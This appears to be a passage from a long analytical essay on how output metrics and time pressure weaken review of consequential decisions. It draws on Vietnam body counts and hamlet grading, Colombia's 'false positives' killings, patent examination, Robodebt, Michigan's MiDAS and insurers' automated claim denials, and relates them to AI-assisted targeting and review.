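*Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) cites another of the survey's questions, about the rules of engagement, which restricted when troops could fire on populated areas. Only 19% of the generals said that the whole chain of command had followed the rules carefully before late 1969, when the massacre of more than 500 civilians at My Lai became public. Another 15% said that officers had not particularly considered the rules from day to day, and the rest thought that officers had followed them fairly well. These answers suggest that restraint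 varied greatly from one command to another, not that the army had given up on it.

Inflated counts did not necessarily make the total for the whole war too high. Moïse points out that Americans could not count most of the communist soldiers who died, because they were killed by bombing, died of disease, or died in fights after which their comrades carried the bodies away. These uncounted deaths at least roughly balanced the false ones. Askonas also thinks the total was sound to within 15 or 20%, but on the grounds that much of it came from fairly cautious estimates of the damage done by artillery and bombing.

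However, a total can be correct even when some of the people counted in it were civilians. Suppose ground units report 100 enemy dead, of whom 40 were farmers, and bombing kills 40 enemy soldiers whom nobody counts. The total of 100 is right, so a headquarters that checked only the total would find no error.

### Many measures and no agreed idea of progress

Daddis argues that the army used many measures of success besides body counts, contrary to the common story. Those tracked by the headquarters in Saigon included road security, air sorties, weapons losses and the population under government control. Askonas, drawing on Daddis's work, counts more than 180 metrics.

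Daddis gives two reasons why the army could not turn all this information into an assessment: few officers had any experience of judging progress against an insurgency, and the army never settled on a strategy. A body count made some sense against North Vietnamese regiments in the Central Highlands, but it did not show whether insurgents were losing control of a village in the Delta. Commanders disagreed about which problem mattered more, so they had no way to decide which numbers mattered more. As a result, headquarters was "measuring everything and, in a real sense, measured nothing". The historian Crane (2012), reviewing the book that grew out of this research, agrees that the system mistakenly counted effort as progress.

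This account of headquarters is convincing, but it doesn't show that the body count was harmless in the field. Of the 180 metrics, the one that mattered most to an officer there was the one his superior asked about on the radio. Askonas, who defends Westmoreland's use of the figures, accepts that the count did serious harm at that level. Having many measures does little to prevent such harm if promotion depends on only one of them. Speedy Express may have been an extreme case, since Ewell pursued the count more keenly than most commanders.

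The trouble extended to headquarters. In 1967, intelligence officers concluded that they had been greatly underestimating the number of communist guerrillas, militia and political workers. Westmoreland blocked the correction because he worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react. That October, headquarters raised its figure for guerrillas but dropped the militias and political workers from the total, which fell from about 296,000 to 236,000. The attrition strategy depended on comparing enemy losses with enemy strength, and commanders had an interest in both numbers.

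Creighton Abrams, who succeeded Westmoreland in 1968, thought population security was a better measure than the body count, but Daddis notes that he never revised the headquarters' metrics to match. Ewell received his promotion under Abrams.

### Grading hamlets by computer

In 1967, the United States and South Vietnam began measuring population security with the Hamlet Evaluation System, in which American district advisers graded rural settlements from A, very secure, to E, very insecure, with a separate category for those under Viet Cong control. The share of hamlets graded A, B or C rose from 40% in January 1967 to 81% in early 1970. Some of that rise was real, but officers whose careers would benefit from good news could influence the results. Moïse still considers the grades more realistic than the body count.

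Two studies in 1968 found that the advisers' judgements did not always match actual conditions, so the government hired a consulting firm to make the grades more objective. From July 1969, advisers and their subordinates answered 169 questions about each hamlet, some monthly and some quarterly, and a mainframe computer turned the answers into a grade.

The computer scored each of 19 topics separately. It started with all five grades equally likely and adjusted the probabilities after every answer. If an answer was twice as likely to come from an A hamlet as from a B hamlet, the computer doubled the odds of an A relative to a B. It then gave an A five points, a B four, and so on down to one for an E, and averaged the points, weighted by the probabilities. A hamlet with a 55% chance of being an A, a 35% chance of being a B and a 10% chance of being a C scored 4.45.

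The computer then rounded this score to the nearest whole number, so 4.45 became a 4, or B. A hamlet with chances of 60%, 30% and 10% scored 4.5 and became an A. Finally, the computer combined the rounded scores two or three at a time until one grade was left. When it combined two, it averaged them and rounded down, so an A and a B made a B. Military planners saw only the final grade for each hamlet, so they could not tell a narrow B from a solid one.

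The result looked more objective than it was. The computer's calculation used the likelihood of each answer in hamlets of each grade, and for at least one topic these figures came from a survey of officers in the field. The officers' estimates varied widely, and the designers threw out the most extreme ones and averaged the rest.

### From grades to bombs

Dell and Querubin drew on declassified files to reconstruct how planners used the grades. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam were not responses to fresh intelligence. Commanders planned most of them in advance, within a preset quota of sorties (flights by single aircraft). They weighed the hamlet grade alongside other factors, including friendly troop positions and enemy movements.

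Before 1968, planners had to answer a detailed set of questions before they could allocate a sortie. As the air war grew, the military shortened this procedure so that planners could allocate large numbers of sorties, which is the clearest sign of throughput pressure in the Vietnam record. The pressure came from a surplus of aircraft and bombs, for which planners had to find targets. The computer did not cause it, because the new grades did not circulate until 1970. The Air Force's favoured metrics were the number of sorties flown and the tonnage of bombs dropped, neither of which depended on what the bombs hit.

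### Did bombing reduce insurgent control?

Planners bombed places where the insurgency was already strong, so a simple comparison of bombed and unbombed hamlets can't answer this question. Dell and Querubin recovered the tables of probabilities from uncatalogued papers and the answers from old computer tapes, and recalculated the unrounded scores that no planner had seen. They then compared hamlets that had only just missed a better grade with hamlets that had only just earned it. The two groups were alike beforehand, but planners saw different grades for them because the scores had been rounded.

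A hamlet's grade affected how often it was bombed. In the quarter after scoring, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near inhabited areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold than for those just above it, against an average of 28%. The chance of a strike in a given month was about 10% for hamlets that just missed an A and 5% for those that just got one. Dell and Querubin found no such gap for scores from 1969, when the computer calculated the grades but nobody sent them to planners. They also found no immediate effect on ground troops, naval attacks or development teams, so later differences between hamlets just below and just above a threshold probably came from the bombing.

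The table gives their estimates of what happened when a hamlet went from no bombing to the average amount, which was strikes in 26% of months until the American withdrawal.

| Outcome | Average | Estimated effect of bombing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad active in the village | 38% | +27 |
| Viet Cong political organisation active | 25% | +25 |
| Armed Viet Cong present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 |
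| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 |
| Local government systematically collects taxes | 70% | −25 |

Bombing therefore strengthened the insurgents' hold. The guerrilla squads are especially strong evidence of this because their members came from the village itself, so insurgents had not simply moved in from elsewhere. Dell and Querubin suggest that bombs often hit civilians, whose families and neighbours then had a reason to join or help the Viet Cong.

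The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. Missing a threshold raised long-run bombing by about four percentage points, so the figures in the table scale up a small difference roughly sixfold. The 95% confidence interval for guerrilla squads is also wide, from about 5 to 49 percentage points, and the result for attacks is even weaker.

Many of the outcomes came from the same questionnaires as the grades, and advisers might have exaggerated Viet Cong activity to justify the strikes. Dell and Querubin checked this against separate military records and opinion surveys and found a similar pattern.

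Dell and Querubin's estimates apply to hamlets that planners bombed only because of the grade. Where planners had good intelligence about an important target, they would have bombed it whatever its grade, and the estimates don't show whether those strikes worked. Dell and Querubin expect their result to hold where planners have little intelligence about their targets, which is most likely when a military speeds up an air war without expanding its intelligence to match, so that the number of strikes outgrows its capacity to vet them.

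Bombing a hamlet also made it less secure, which lowered its score the next quarter and made another strike more likely. A planner who looked only at the latest grade would see that the hamlet was dangerous, but not that earlier strikes had helped make it so.

The study also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two military regions. The Marines, who commanded the northernmost region, placed small units in villages and tracked their work on local security and development. The army, which commanded the region next to it, relied on heavy firepower and tracked the body count. Hamlets just on the Marines' side had fewer Viet Cong attacks and were less likely to have armed Viet Cong present. But the two services differed in strategy as well as in what they counted, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the metric.

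### How closely this resembles AI target lists

The hamlet grading system resembles modern systems that score people or places as possible targets. A computer combined many uncertain answers into a single rating, and the people who used the rating could not see how close the hamlet had come to a different one. Planners had to meet a quota, checks were shortened, and the consequences of past strikes became new data. But the computer graded every hamlet, including the safe ones, and did not recommend attacks. It rated places four times a year, whereas a modern system may name individuals every day.

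The body count resembles AI targeting mainly in its incentives, which also appear in present-day strike tallies. Superiors rewarded high counts, and the people who produced the counts also decided whom to include. A similar reward led to later killings by the Colombian army, and the evidence of cause and effect is better in that case.

The 9th Division had too few suspects, whereas AI can propose more than people can check. The Viet Cong were hard to find, and the division's soldiers made up the shortfall by treating farmers who ran as enemies. Speedy Express is therefore strong evidence that an output metric can ruin vetting on its own, but it isn't evidence of what a surplus of proposals adds. A list of plausible targets might have relieved some of the pressure to invent them. It would also have removed the main limit on Ewell's count, which was how many people his soldiers could find.

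## Natural experiments: Colombian army killings and United States patent review

Nobody can observe how the 9th Division would have behaved in the same months without the pressure for a high body count. A natural experiment provides a comparison with similar people who felt less pressure. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets in this way, and two other studies compare decision-makers. In Colombia, some army officers had more to gain than others from reporting kills. In the United States, patent examiners get less time per application with each promotion.

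### Rewards for kills in Colombia

Álvaro Uribe became president of Colombia in August 2002 and greatly expanded the war against two left-wing guerrilla groups, the FARC and the ELN. Over the next six years, soldiers across the country abducted civilians or lured them to remote places, shot them, put weapons on the bodies and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these victims "false positives". Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues write in *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (2020) that soldiers typically chose people at the margins of society, such as petty criminals, the homeless and the mentally ill. The staging was often careless; one dead man wore his right boot on his left foot.

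Soldiers had several reasons to do this. A secret army directive of November 2005 set payments for killing or capturing members of illegal groups. It limited the number of rewards for guerrilla leaders to 15 but set no limit for ordinary fighters. No superior had to authorise the operation in advance, and a unit could use intelligence gathered afterwards to justify a killing. The payments were meant for civilian informants, but the directive did not exclude soldiers, some of whom collected them.

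Informal rewards included medals, promotions and time off. One soldier told Philip Alston, a United Nations investigator, that a kill earned his unit 15 days' leave, and that soldiers tried to "earn" time off as important holidays approached.

Under these rules there was almost no vetting. The same unit could choose the target, carry out the killing and assemble the evidence that the killing was justified. Acemoglu and colleagues quote the economist Canice Prendergast's rule that an employer should never offer performance pay where "a person both diagnoses and cures the problem".

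### The court's count

The 2016 peace agreement with the FARC created a transitional court, the Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP). In 2021, the court put the number of victims between 2002 and 2008 at 6,402. In April 2026, according to Justice Info's *More than 7,800 Colombian civilians murdered by military*, it announced a total of 7,837 after receiving new sources and widening the period to 1990–2016. By November the total had reached 7,961. Because the later totals cover a longer period, they do not replace 6,402 as the figure for Uribe's first six years.

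The court's ruling of November 2026 also includes a much lower number. Radio Santa Fe's *JEP identifica a 10 generales retirados del Ejército como máximos responsables* (2026) reports that the judges have established the time, place and circumstances of 2,702 killings between 2002 and 2008. The larger totals count named victims from databases, reports and testimony, and the judges have not reconstructed every one of those deaths. The killings they did reconstruct peaked at 856 in 2007, when the government began to change its policy.

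The court also examined a representative sample of 796 combat deaths that 19 army units on the Caribbean coast had reported between 2002 and 2008, and found that 604 were unlawful (JEP, 2025). The precision of those units' reports, meaning the share that were genuine, was therefore only 24%.

The judges concluded that the killings spread nationwide between 2005 and 2008 because of an unwritten policy that made combat deaths the main indicator of success. They named ten retired generals as among those most responsible. One was Mario Montoya, who commanded the army from 2006 to 2008. According to the ruling, he introduced measures that only appeared to deal with irregularities as they came to light (Europa Press, *La JEP señala a diez generales del Ejército de Colombia*, 2026). Montoya and two others had refused to accept responsibility, so their cases now go to a contested prosecution.

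### Colonels who wanted promotion

The court could trace a policy through the chain of command, but it did not compare units that had more reason to kill with units that had less. Acemoglu and colleagues used a shortage of generals to make that comparison. The armed forces had nearly tripled, from about 160,000 soldiers to 430,000, and the army did not have enough generals to lead its new brigades, so it put colonels in charge of some of them.

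Promotion from colonel to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career. A colonel commanding a brigade was competing for that promotion and would be judged by the brigade's results, while a general had already been promoted. In one brigade, an officer who confessed to 57 false positives said that the colonel in command wanted the brigade to rank first in kills and got rid of people who missed their quota. A general then took over, investigated the killings and dismissed the officer. The brigade's reported kills fell from 181 a year to 60.

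To work out what to expect across the country, Acemoglu and colleagues extended Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. An officer can put effort into fighting guerrillas or into killing civilians and passing them off as guerrillas. In the simplest case, where neither activity makes the other easier or harder, the effort that goes into killing civilians is

π × s × α / c.

Here *s* is the strength of the reward for reported kills, π is how much the officer cares about that reward, α is how easily a false kill passes for a real one, and *c* is how quickly the burden on the officer grows with this kind of effort. Because the first three terms are multiplied together, a large reward and courts that miss false kills each do little damage without the other.

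The study covers 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010. Its data on killings come from a Jesuit research centre that draws on newspapers and on local reports, especially from the clergy. The researchers measured how weak a municipality's courts were by the share of all complaints against public officials in 1995–1999 that concerned judicial staff. The table shows averages per municipality per year.

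| | 2000–2002 | 2003–2008 | 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents with false positives | 0.010 | 0.132 | 0.007 |
| Civilians killed in them | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.008 |
| Incidents in which government forces killed rebels | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.058 |
| Rebels killed in them | 1.267 | 0.868 | 0.185 |

Incidents with false positives became 13 times as frequent in the years of high rewards, while the number of real rebels killed fell by almost a third. But these averages cannot isolate the effect of the rewards, because the war was changing in other ways. For example, the guerrillas were withdrawing to more remote areas.

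Comparing commanders removes the effect of changes that affected the whole country. False positives rose more where colonels led a larger share of the brigades. Roughly converted, the estimate implies that a municipality entirely under colonels had about 0.04 more incidents a year than it would have had under generals, against an average of 0.13. Given the margin of error, the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly twice as large. False positives also rose more where the courts were weak, and that estimate is more precise.

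| Change | False positive incidents | Incidents in which forces killed real rebels |
|---|---|---|
| Generals command every brigade | about 7% fewer | about 2% fewer |
| Every municipality's courts match the best | about 10% fewer | 1–1.5% more |

By these estimates, less ambitious commanders and better courts would have saved lives at little cost to the fight against the guerrillas.

The reductions are small compared with a thirteenfold rise. Colonels held only 22% of the commands on average in those years, which limits how much replacing them could have reduced the killings. The generals' brigades also faced the rewards, so comparing brigades doesn't capture any effect the rewards had on all of them. Acemoglu and colleagues think this common effect may have been much larger, but the evidence is mostly that the killings surged after 2003 and collapsed after 2008. The court's decision to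 blame generals is consistent with this account, because those it named held posts above the brigades and could influence what every brigade commander had to deliver.

### Rival explanations and the effect on security

Where courts were weak, false positives rose but guerrilla deaths did not. This is evidence against the explanation that the army killed more civilians by accident because it was fighting harder. If that were the cause, guerrilla deaths should have risen too, because units facing weak courts could have claimed accidental victims as kills and so had more reason to fight. The planted weapons are also hard to explain as accidents.

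The extra killings in colonels' areas disappeared after 2008, even though colonels led an even larger share of brigades than before. This is good evidence that rank alone did not cause the extra killings, but it does not prove that the rewards did. In 2008, the press exposed the army's murder of 22 men from Soacha, a town near Bogotá. The government then removed senior officers and created a special unit of prosecutors at the same time as it ended the rewards. Colonels may have controlled their troops less well than generals did, and fear of exposure could have restrained badly controlled soldiers as well as ambitious colonels.

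The rewards do not seem to have improved security. Guerrilla and paramilitary attacks fell no faster in areas under colonels, where the incentive to show results was strongest. Government forces there were about four percentage points less likely to launch an attack in a given year than they would otherwise have been. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that the killings may have reduced trust in the army and so made its task harder, though they call this speculative.

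Complaints against judicial staff also became relatively more common in these areas, which is consistent with officers undermining the courts that might expose them. This result is less certain because areas under colonels already looked different in 2002, except when the researchers excluded extreme observations.

Acemoglu and colleagues do not present their main estimates as proof of cause and effect. The army did not assign colonels at random. The estimated effect of colonels shrinks by 30–50% when the analysis allows each municipality its own trend, and it is not statistically significant without controls for local conditions. Under the model, ambitious colonels should do the most harm where courts are weakest, but the data were too imprecise to confirm this.

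The record of killings is also incomplete. It lists 1,513 victims for 1988–2011, less than a quarter of the court's count for 2002–2008 alone. The low count makes it unlikely that the researchers mistook many real guerrillas for civilians, but the estimates could be wrong if killings in some kinds of area are more likely to be missing.

Comparing the same officer before and after promotion would have controlled for differences in character, but only 13 of the 158 brigade commanders had led a brigade at both ranks, too few to make the comparison.

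### Patent examiners who lose time

Far more people move up the ranks at the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners read each patent application, search earlier patents and publications for evidence that the idea is old or obvious, and then grant or refuse the patent. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications*, studied what examiners do when they have less time for this work.

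Examiners get an average of 19 hours per application, but the office expects senior examiners to work faster. Each promotion cuts the allotted hours by roughly 10–15%, as Wasserman explained in written answers to the US Senate. Examiners in the top grade therefore get about half as long per application as those in the lowest, and have to review about twice as many in the same working week.

Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's decisions across successive grades as the examiner was promoted, so lasting differences between people, such as a strict temperament, cannot explain the results. After promotion, examiners searched less and granted more, and Naito adds that the patents they granted had lower average validity.

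IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports that, across 1.4 million applications, examiners at grade 14 had a grant rate 29% higher than those at grade 7. Frakes and Wasserman also estimated that doubling examination time would lower the office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. The grade comparison is between different people, so it is weaker evidence than the changes within one examiner's career. The 19-point estimate requires some extrapolation because the most junior examiners already have the most time.

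To call the extra patents mistakes, Frakes and Wasserman have to assume that examiners with enough time are right on average. The extra patents were not as good as the others, which counts against the objection that junior examiners use their longer review time to find fault with sound applications and stop once promoted. If that were true, the two groups of patents should have been about equally good.

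Experience is a more serious rival explanation. As the discussant of an early version of the study noted in Written Description (2014), Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat had already found that experienced examiners grant more patents, and their results suggested that this was not just because of who stays in the job. Examiners tend to gain experience and promotion together, but researchers can separate the two by looking at examiners who gain experience without changing grade. Grant rates should climb gradually within a grade if experience raises them, but jump at promotion if the loss of hours does.

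Frakes and Wasserman split the upper grades into two-year stretches to look for this difference. In a comment to the patent office, they caution that the two effects are very hard to separate, especially in the lower grades, where examiners tend not to stay long. The evidence is therefore more convincing for senior examiners, though promotion may also bring them other changes, such as looser supervision.

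The study also concerns a cut in hours that the office planned and examiners could foresee, and a sudden surge in applications may have different effects. Japan may provide a test. Its patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total. According to Naito, the trade press linked the surge to drafting with AI.

### Why less time led to approvals

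An examiner who runs out of time cannot easily refuse everything that remains. Frakes and Wasserman point out that the office must presume that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who has found nothing wrong has no basis for a refusal. A refusal requires a specific objection and written reasons. Unlike a grant, it may not close the file, because applicants can file again, which adds to the backlog. The Hamilton Project (2023) describes a proposal by Frakes and Wasserman to limit these repeat applications.

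Suppose an examiner has 19 hours, spends three reading the application and reserves three for writing up a refusal. That leaves 13 hours for searching. If the total is halved to nine and a half hours, reading and writing still take six, so search time falls to three and a half hours, a cut of almost three-quarters.

Under the search formula from Lijo's model, if half of all applications deserve refusal and finding the reason takes six hours on average, the examiner with 19 hours detects 89% of the bad applications and grants 56% of all applications. The examiner with half the time detects 44% and grants 78%. About one in ten of the first examiner's patents is invalid, compared with more than one in three of the second's. Both examiners are honest, apply the same standard and earn nothing extra for a grant, but the second finds fewer reasons to refuse because they have less time to search.

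The patent office as a whole has a financial reason to approve applications. Examination fees cover less than half the cost of examining them, and Wasserman said in her Senate testimony that the office relies heavily on fees it collects only if it grants a patent. This may help explain why the office tolerates short review times, but it is a poor explanation for what happens after a promotion, because the fees stay the same when an examiner moves up a grade.

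Time pressure favours the decision that takes less time to complete. In the patent study, examiners became more lenient when they had less time for each patent application, but Naito goes too far in generalising this to other reviewers. A recruiter with 500 job applications and an afternoon to read them will reject most after a glance, because a rejection takes a standard email and an acceptance takes an hour's interview.

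### Which option is cheaper in AI review

In AI review, which option takes less work depends partly on the steps the software requires. A benefits clerk who can confirm a proposed debt with one click but must write a paragraph to overrule it is in much the same position as the patent examiner. If the debt takes effect unless someone objects within a week, approval takes no time. If unread proposals expire instead, a backlog leads to fewer actions.

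Naito points out that accepting a proposal can create work, such as revising a treatment plan or writing a software patch, and that this work does not shrink as the AI becomes more accurate. A doctor who would have to revise the plan and explain it to the patient has a reason to turn down a doubtful suggestion, but the clerk has no such reason if another department handles disputes over the debts. If AI agents also carry out the approved actions, fewer reviewers will have this reason to turn down doubtful proposals.

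An organisation can narrow the difference in work between rejecting and approving a proposal. It could have software draft the reasons for rejections as well as the proposals, or require written reasons for approvals too. In the patent example, if software wrote up the refusal, the hurried examiner would have three more hours to search and would detect 66% of the bad applications instead of 44%. The examiner would still need time to find the objection, and the organisation would lose the benefit if it used the saved time to set a higher quota.

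## Official inquiries: automated benefit debts and insurance denials

Patent examiners who are short of time tend to grant patents, because refusing takes more work. Some welfare agencies and health insurers have made the harmful decision the easier one by using software that raises a debt or refuses a claim unless somebody intervenes. Several of these systems led to inquiries or lawsuits, which revealed internal documents about who wanted the savings and how much checking remained.

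### Robodebt and the promised savings

In its May 2015 budget, the Australian government expected to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years by tightening control of welfare payments. It expected most of the savings to come from people who had earned more than they told the welfare agency, Centrelink. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had devised the method. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, agreed in February 2015 that officials should develop it. The scheme became known as Robodebt, and a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported on it in 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces the commission's overview.

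For years the department had compared the income that recipients declared with their tax records. Each year officers selected the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for detailed pay records. The department decided whether to raise a debt only after this review.

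The new plan covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. Officers would have needed 43 years to process them at the old rate, so the savings depended on handling them without officers.

The plan also overestimated the savings from the extra cases, forecasting a gross $1.1 billion, or about $1,270 per discrepancy. A discrepancy does not always mean an overpayment, and the commission thought officers had probably already found most of the money owed for those years, because they had started with the largest cases. In effect, the department loosened its threshold, which usually lowers precision, while removing the check that could have caught the extra false alarms.

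In September 2016 the scheme went from a limited release involving about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 letters a week. Officers had previously worked through that many reviews in a year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a letter only opened a case.

### How averaging created debts

The letter told the recipient to go online and explain the discrepancy. If the recipient didn't reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread the earnings evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year. But the law based each fortnight's benefit on what the person had actually earned in that fortnight.

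A hypothetical student has no work from July to December and receives a benefit for those 13 fortnights. In January the student leaves the benefit for a job that pays $1,000 a fortnight until the end of June. The employer reports $13,000 for the financial year, and the software divides this by 26 to get $500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $300 (a simplified rule), the software calculates that Centrelink overpaid the student by $100 in each of the 13 fortnights. It raises a debt of $1,300 and can add a 10% penalty, for a total of $1,430, although the student owes nothing. Every figure used in the calculation is correct, so better data-matching would not prevent the error.

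Deanna Amato's case shows how wrong the software's calculations could be. It calculated that she owed $2,754. Centrelink sent eight letters about the debt to her old address, and she learned of it only when the government took her whole tax refund of $1,709.87, according to Information Age. Her lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid (2019) reported that Centrelink recalculated the overpayment as $1.48 after she went to court.

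The department could have foreseen that many people would not reply, because only about 40% of recipients had made contact in its 2015 pilots. Even so, the designers deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters, and officers had instructions to send people back to the website. By late January 2017, the software had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online system. To disprove a debt, recipients might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised them to keep payslips for six months.

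Robodebt therefore moved the work of checking from the department to people who often could not do it. When someone did not reply, the debt went through without any official looking at it, so the bad debts in those cases were not the result of tired or hurried officials approving them.

### Legal advice and a failed inquiry

In late 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging income might not be consistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. The paper Morrison signed in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards said it needed none and did not mention averaging. The commission found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have thought the plan had fundamentally changed.

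By January 2017, within months of the full launch, newspapers and social media carried many reports of people with demonstrably wrong debts. Some had first heard of the debt from a debt collector. Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics.

The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office handles complaints about government agencies, then investigated the system. Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, criticised its planning and testing but judged it "capable of accurately calculating the debt", according to Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017). That was true if recipients supplied their fortnightly pay, but most did not. Officials had also given the Ombudsman a new legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort. They handed over the 2014 advice only when pressed, and gave an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied.

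Averaging continued for more than two years after that inquiry. In November 2019, the government conceded in Amato's case that the averaging behind her debt was unlawful, as Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019) recounts. By an estimate in *Accountability and justice*, the programme raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued 381,000 of them for almost $752 million.

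The commission blamed haste and a lack of interest in whether the scheme was legal, and it criticised public servants for how far they went to oblige ministers who wanted savings. The evidence showed very little fraud in the welfare system, according to a summary released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Shorten, the minister responsible for Centrelink when the commission reported, cited its finding that the scheme had a net cost of about $565 million. In June 2026 a court approved the largest class action settlement in Australian history, which brought the cost to the government above $2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people are to receive compensation.

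Individuals have faced fewer consequences. The royal commission had rejected part of Morrison's evidence as untrue, but Australia's anti-corruption commission cleared him in March 2026. *Australian Robodebt coverup deepens* (Head, 2026), an openly partisan account on a socialist website, presents this as part of a cover-up.

### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013, the Unemployment Insurance Agency in the US state of Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to decide that people had obtained benefits by fraud. The agency told Northern Express that the system was meant to find fraud and free staff to help people who qualified for benefits. Its account included no promised sum like Australia's.

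The agency did gain money, however. According to the Michigan League for Public Policy, Michigan charged a penalty of four times the overpayment, so a person accused of taking $1,000 owed $5,000 in total. Federal law required a penalty of only 15%. The agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to legislative figures cited by the Small Business Association of Michigan. This growth gave officials little financial reason to look for false accusations, though it does not prove that they wanted them.

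MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases before the agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. The state later reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965 (93%), according to Michigan Building Trades (2017).

The computer had handled those cases alone. The agency then turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. After reviewing roughly half of them, it had reversed about 44% of those reviewed, according to the Associated Press (2017), or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). These rates are well below the 93% for computer-only cases, which suggests that human involvement helped, but the agency did not assign cases to staff at random, so staff may simply have had stronger cases. Staff involvement was also a poor check, since almost half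 of the reviewed accusations were still reversed.

WKAR (2017) reported that by August 2017 the state had reviewed more than 62,000 cases, reversed about 44,000 and begun to refund $20.8 million. A month earlier it had dropped criminal charges against 186 people. The final review covered only people who had not appealed, and their error rate could be higher or lower than the rate among people who had. People with obvious proof of innocence may have already appealed, but people who could afford a lawyer may have done so too.

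Appeals helped to expose the errors. According to Government Technology, appeal judges' decisions and internal records suggested that some data had gone wrong during transfer from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe to MiDAS. Officials would not confirm or deny this. If so, MiDAS was making wrong proposals because of a fault that an employee with the original file might have spotted. Sander Levin, a member of Congress, pressed for the wider review after the first results came out, and the agency now requires a person to verify each finding of fraud.

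### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, kept a doctor in the process. Its PxDx system compares the diagnosis on a claim with the treatment. If the pair is on Cigna's list, the system approves the claim automatically, a reporter explained in an OPB broadcast. Claims without a match go to a company doctor, who can reject them on medical grounds without opening the patient's file.

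Internal records obtained by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum show that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Reviewing each file for five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours. One medical director denied about 60,000 claims in a single month, which would take about 20 hours at the average speed.

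Cigna called the reporting "riddled with factual errors", according to Becker's, and told Healthcare Dive that PxDx was a standard review similar to other insurers'. It also argued that PxDx pays doctors quickly and gives medical directors more time for complex cases, and that a denial should not cost patients more if they use doctors in Cigna's network. Automatic approval of clear claims probably does save everyone time, but that doesn't explain why a doctor needed to sign the denials if the doctor added no medical judgement. Patients who sued in California in 2023 said that state law required individual review of each case.

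The records are strong evidence of rubber-stamping, since nobody can assess a medical case in 1.2 seconds. They do not show how many of the denials were wrong. A fixed list might be right nearly all the time for some treatments and often wrong for others, and someone would have to review a random sample of the files to find out.

### UnitedHealth's predicted stays

UnitedHealth's nH Predict program forecasts how long a patient will need post-acute care, such as a stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. A lawsuit filed in November 2023 accuses the company of using the program to deny care to older people in Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run plans within Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for people over 65. The lawsuit could cover thousands of people in 21 states, according to Payerchin's *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage,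 lawsuit says* (2023). UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions.

The health news outlet STAT, which first exposed the program, reported that managers gave staff targets for keeping patients' stays close to the forecast. If so, a person still made each decision, but an employee who thought a patient needed another week could not say so without missing a target. The forecast would also look more accurate than it was, because staff were ending stays near the predicted day.

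The best-known figure from the case, a 90% error rate, is the share of appealed denials that patients won, not the share of all denials that were wrong. If an insurer denies 1,000 patients, ten appeal and nine win, the rate is 90%, but the total number of wrong denials could be nine or several hundred. The appeals may not be representative, because patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal and the sickest may be least able to.

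The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, and its majority staff then wrote *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). The American Hospital Association (2024), whose members lose money when insurers refuse to pay, said that all three refused post-acute care far more often than other kinds of care between 2019 and 2022. Axios (2024) reported that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate rose each year as the company automated its reviews.

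The staff accused the insurers of using denials to raise profits. The timing is consistent with this, but it isn't enough to separate the effect of the software from the effect of a decision to spend less. LeadingAge, a trade body for care providers, also describes huge increases in the number of requests insurers required, which could have changed the mix of cases.

The lawsuit may produce better evidence. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that by September 2026 the suit had survived a major challenge and forced UnitedHealth to hand over internal information. That information could show whether managers enforced the reported targets and how often staff departed from the forecast.

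### Medicare pays for spending averted

Traditional Medicare has mostly let doctors treat patients without prior authorization, or advance approval. In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot called WISeR, which requires that approval for selected procedures in six states. Private companies review the requests, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, invited them to use AI. The procedures include steroid injections and back surgery that often bring patients little benefit.

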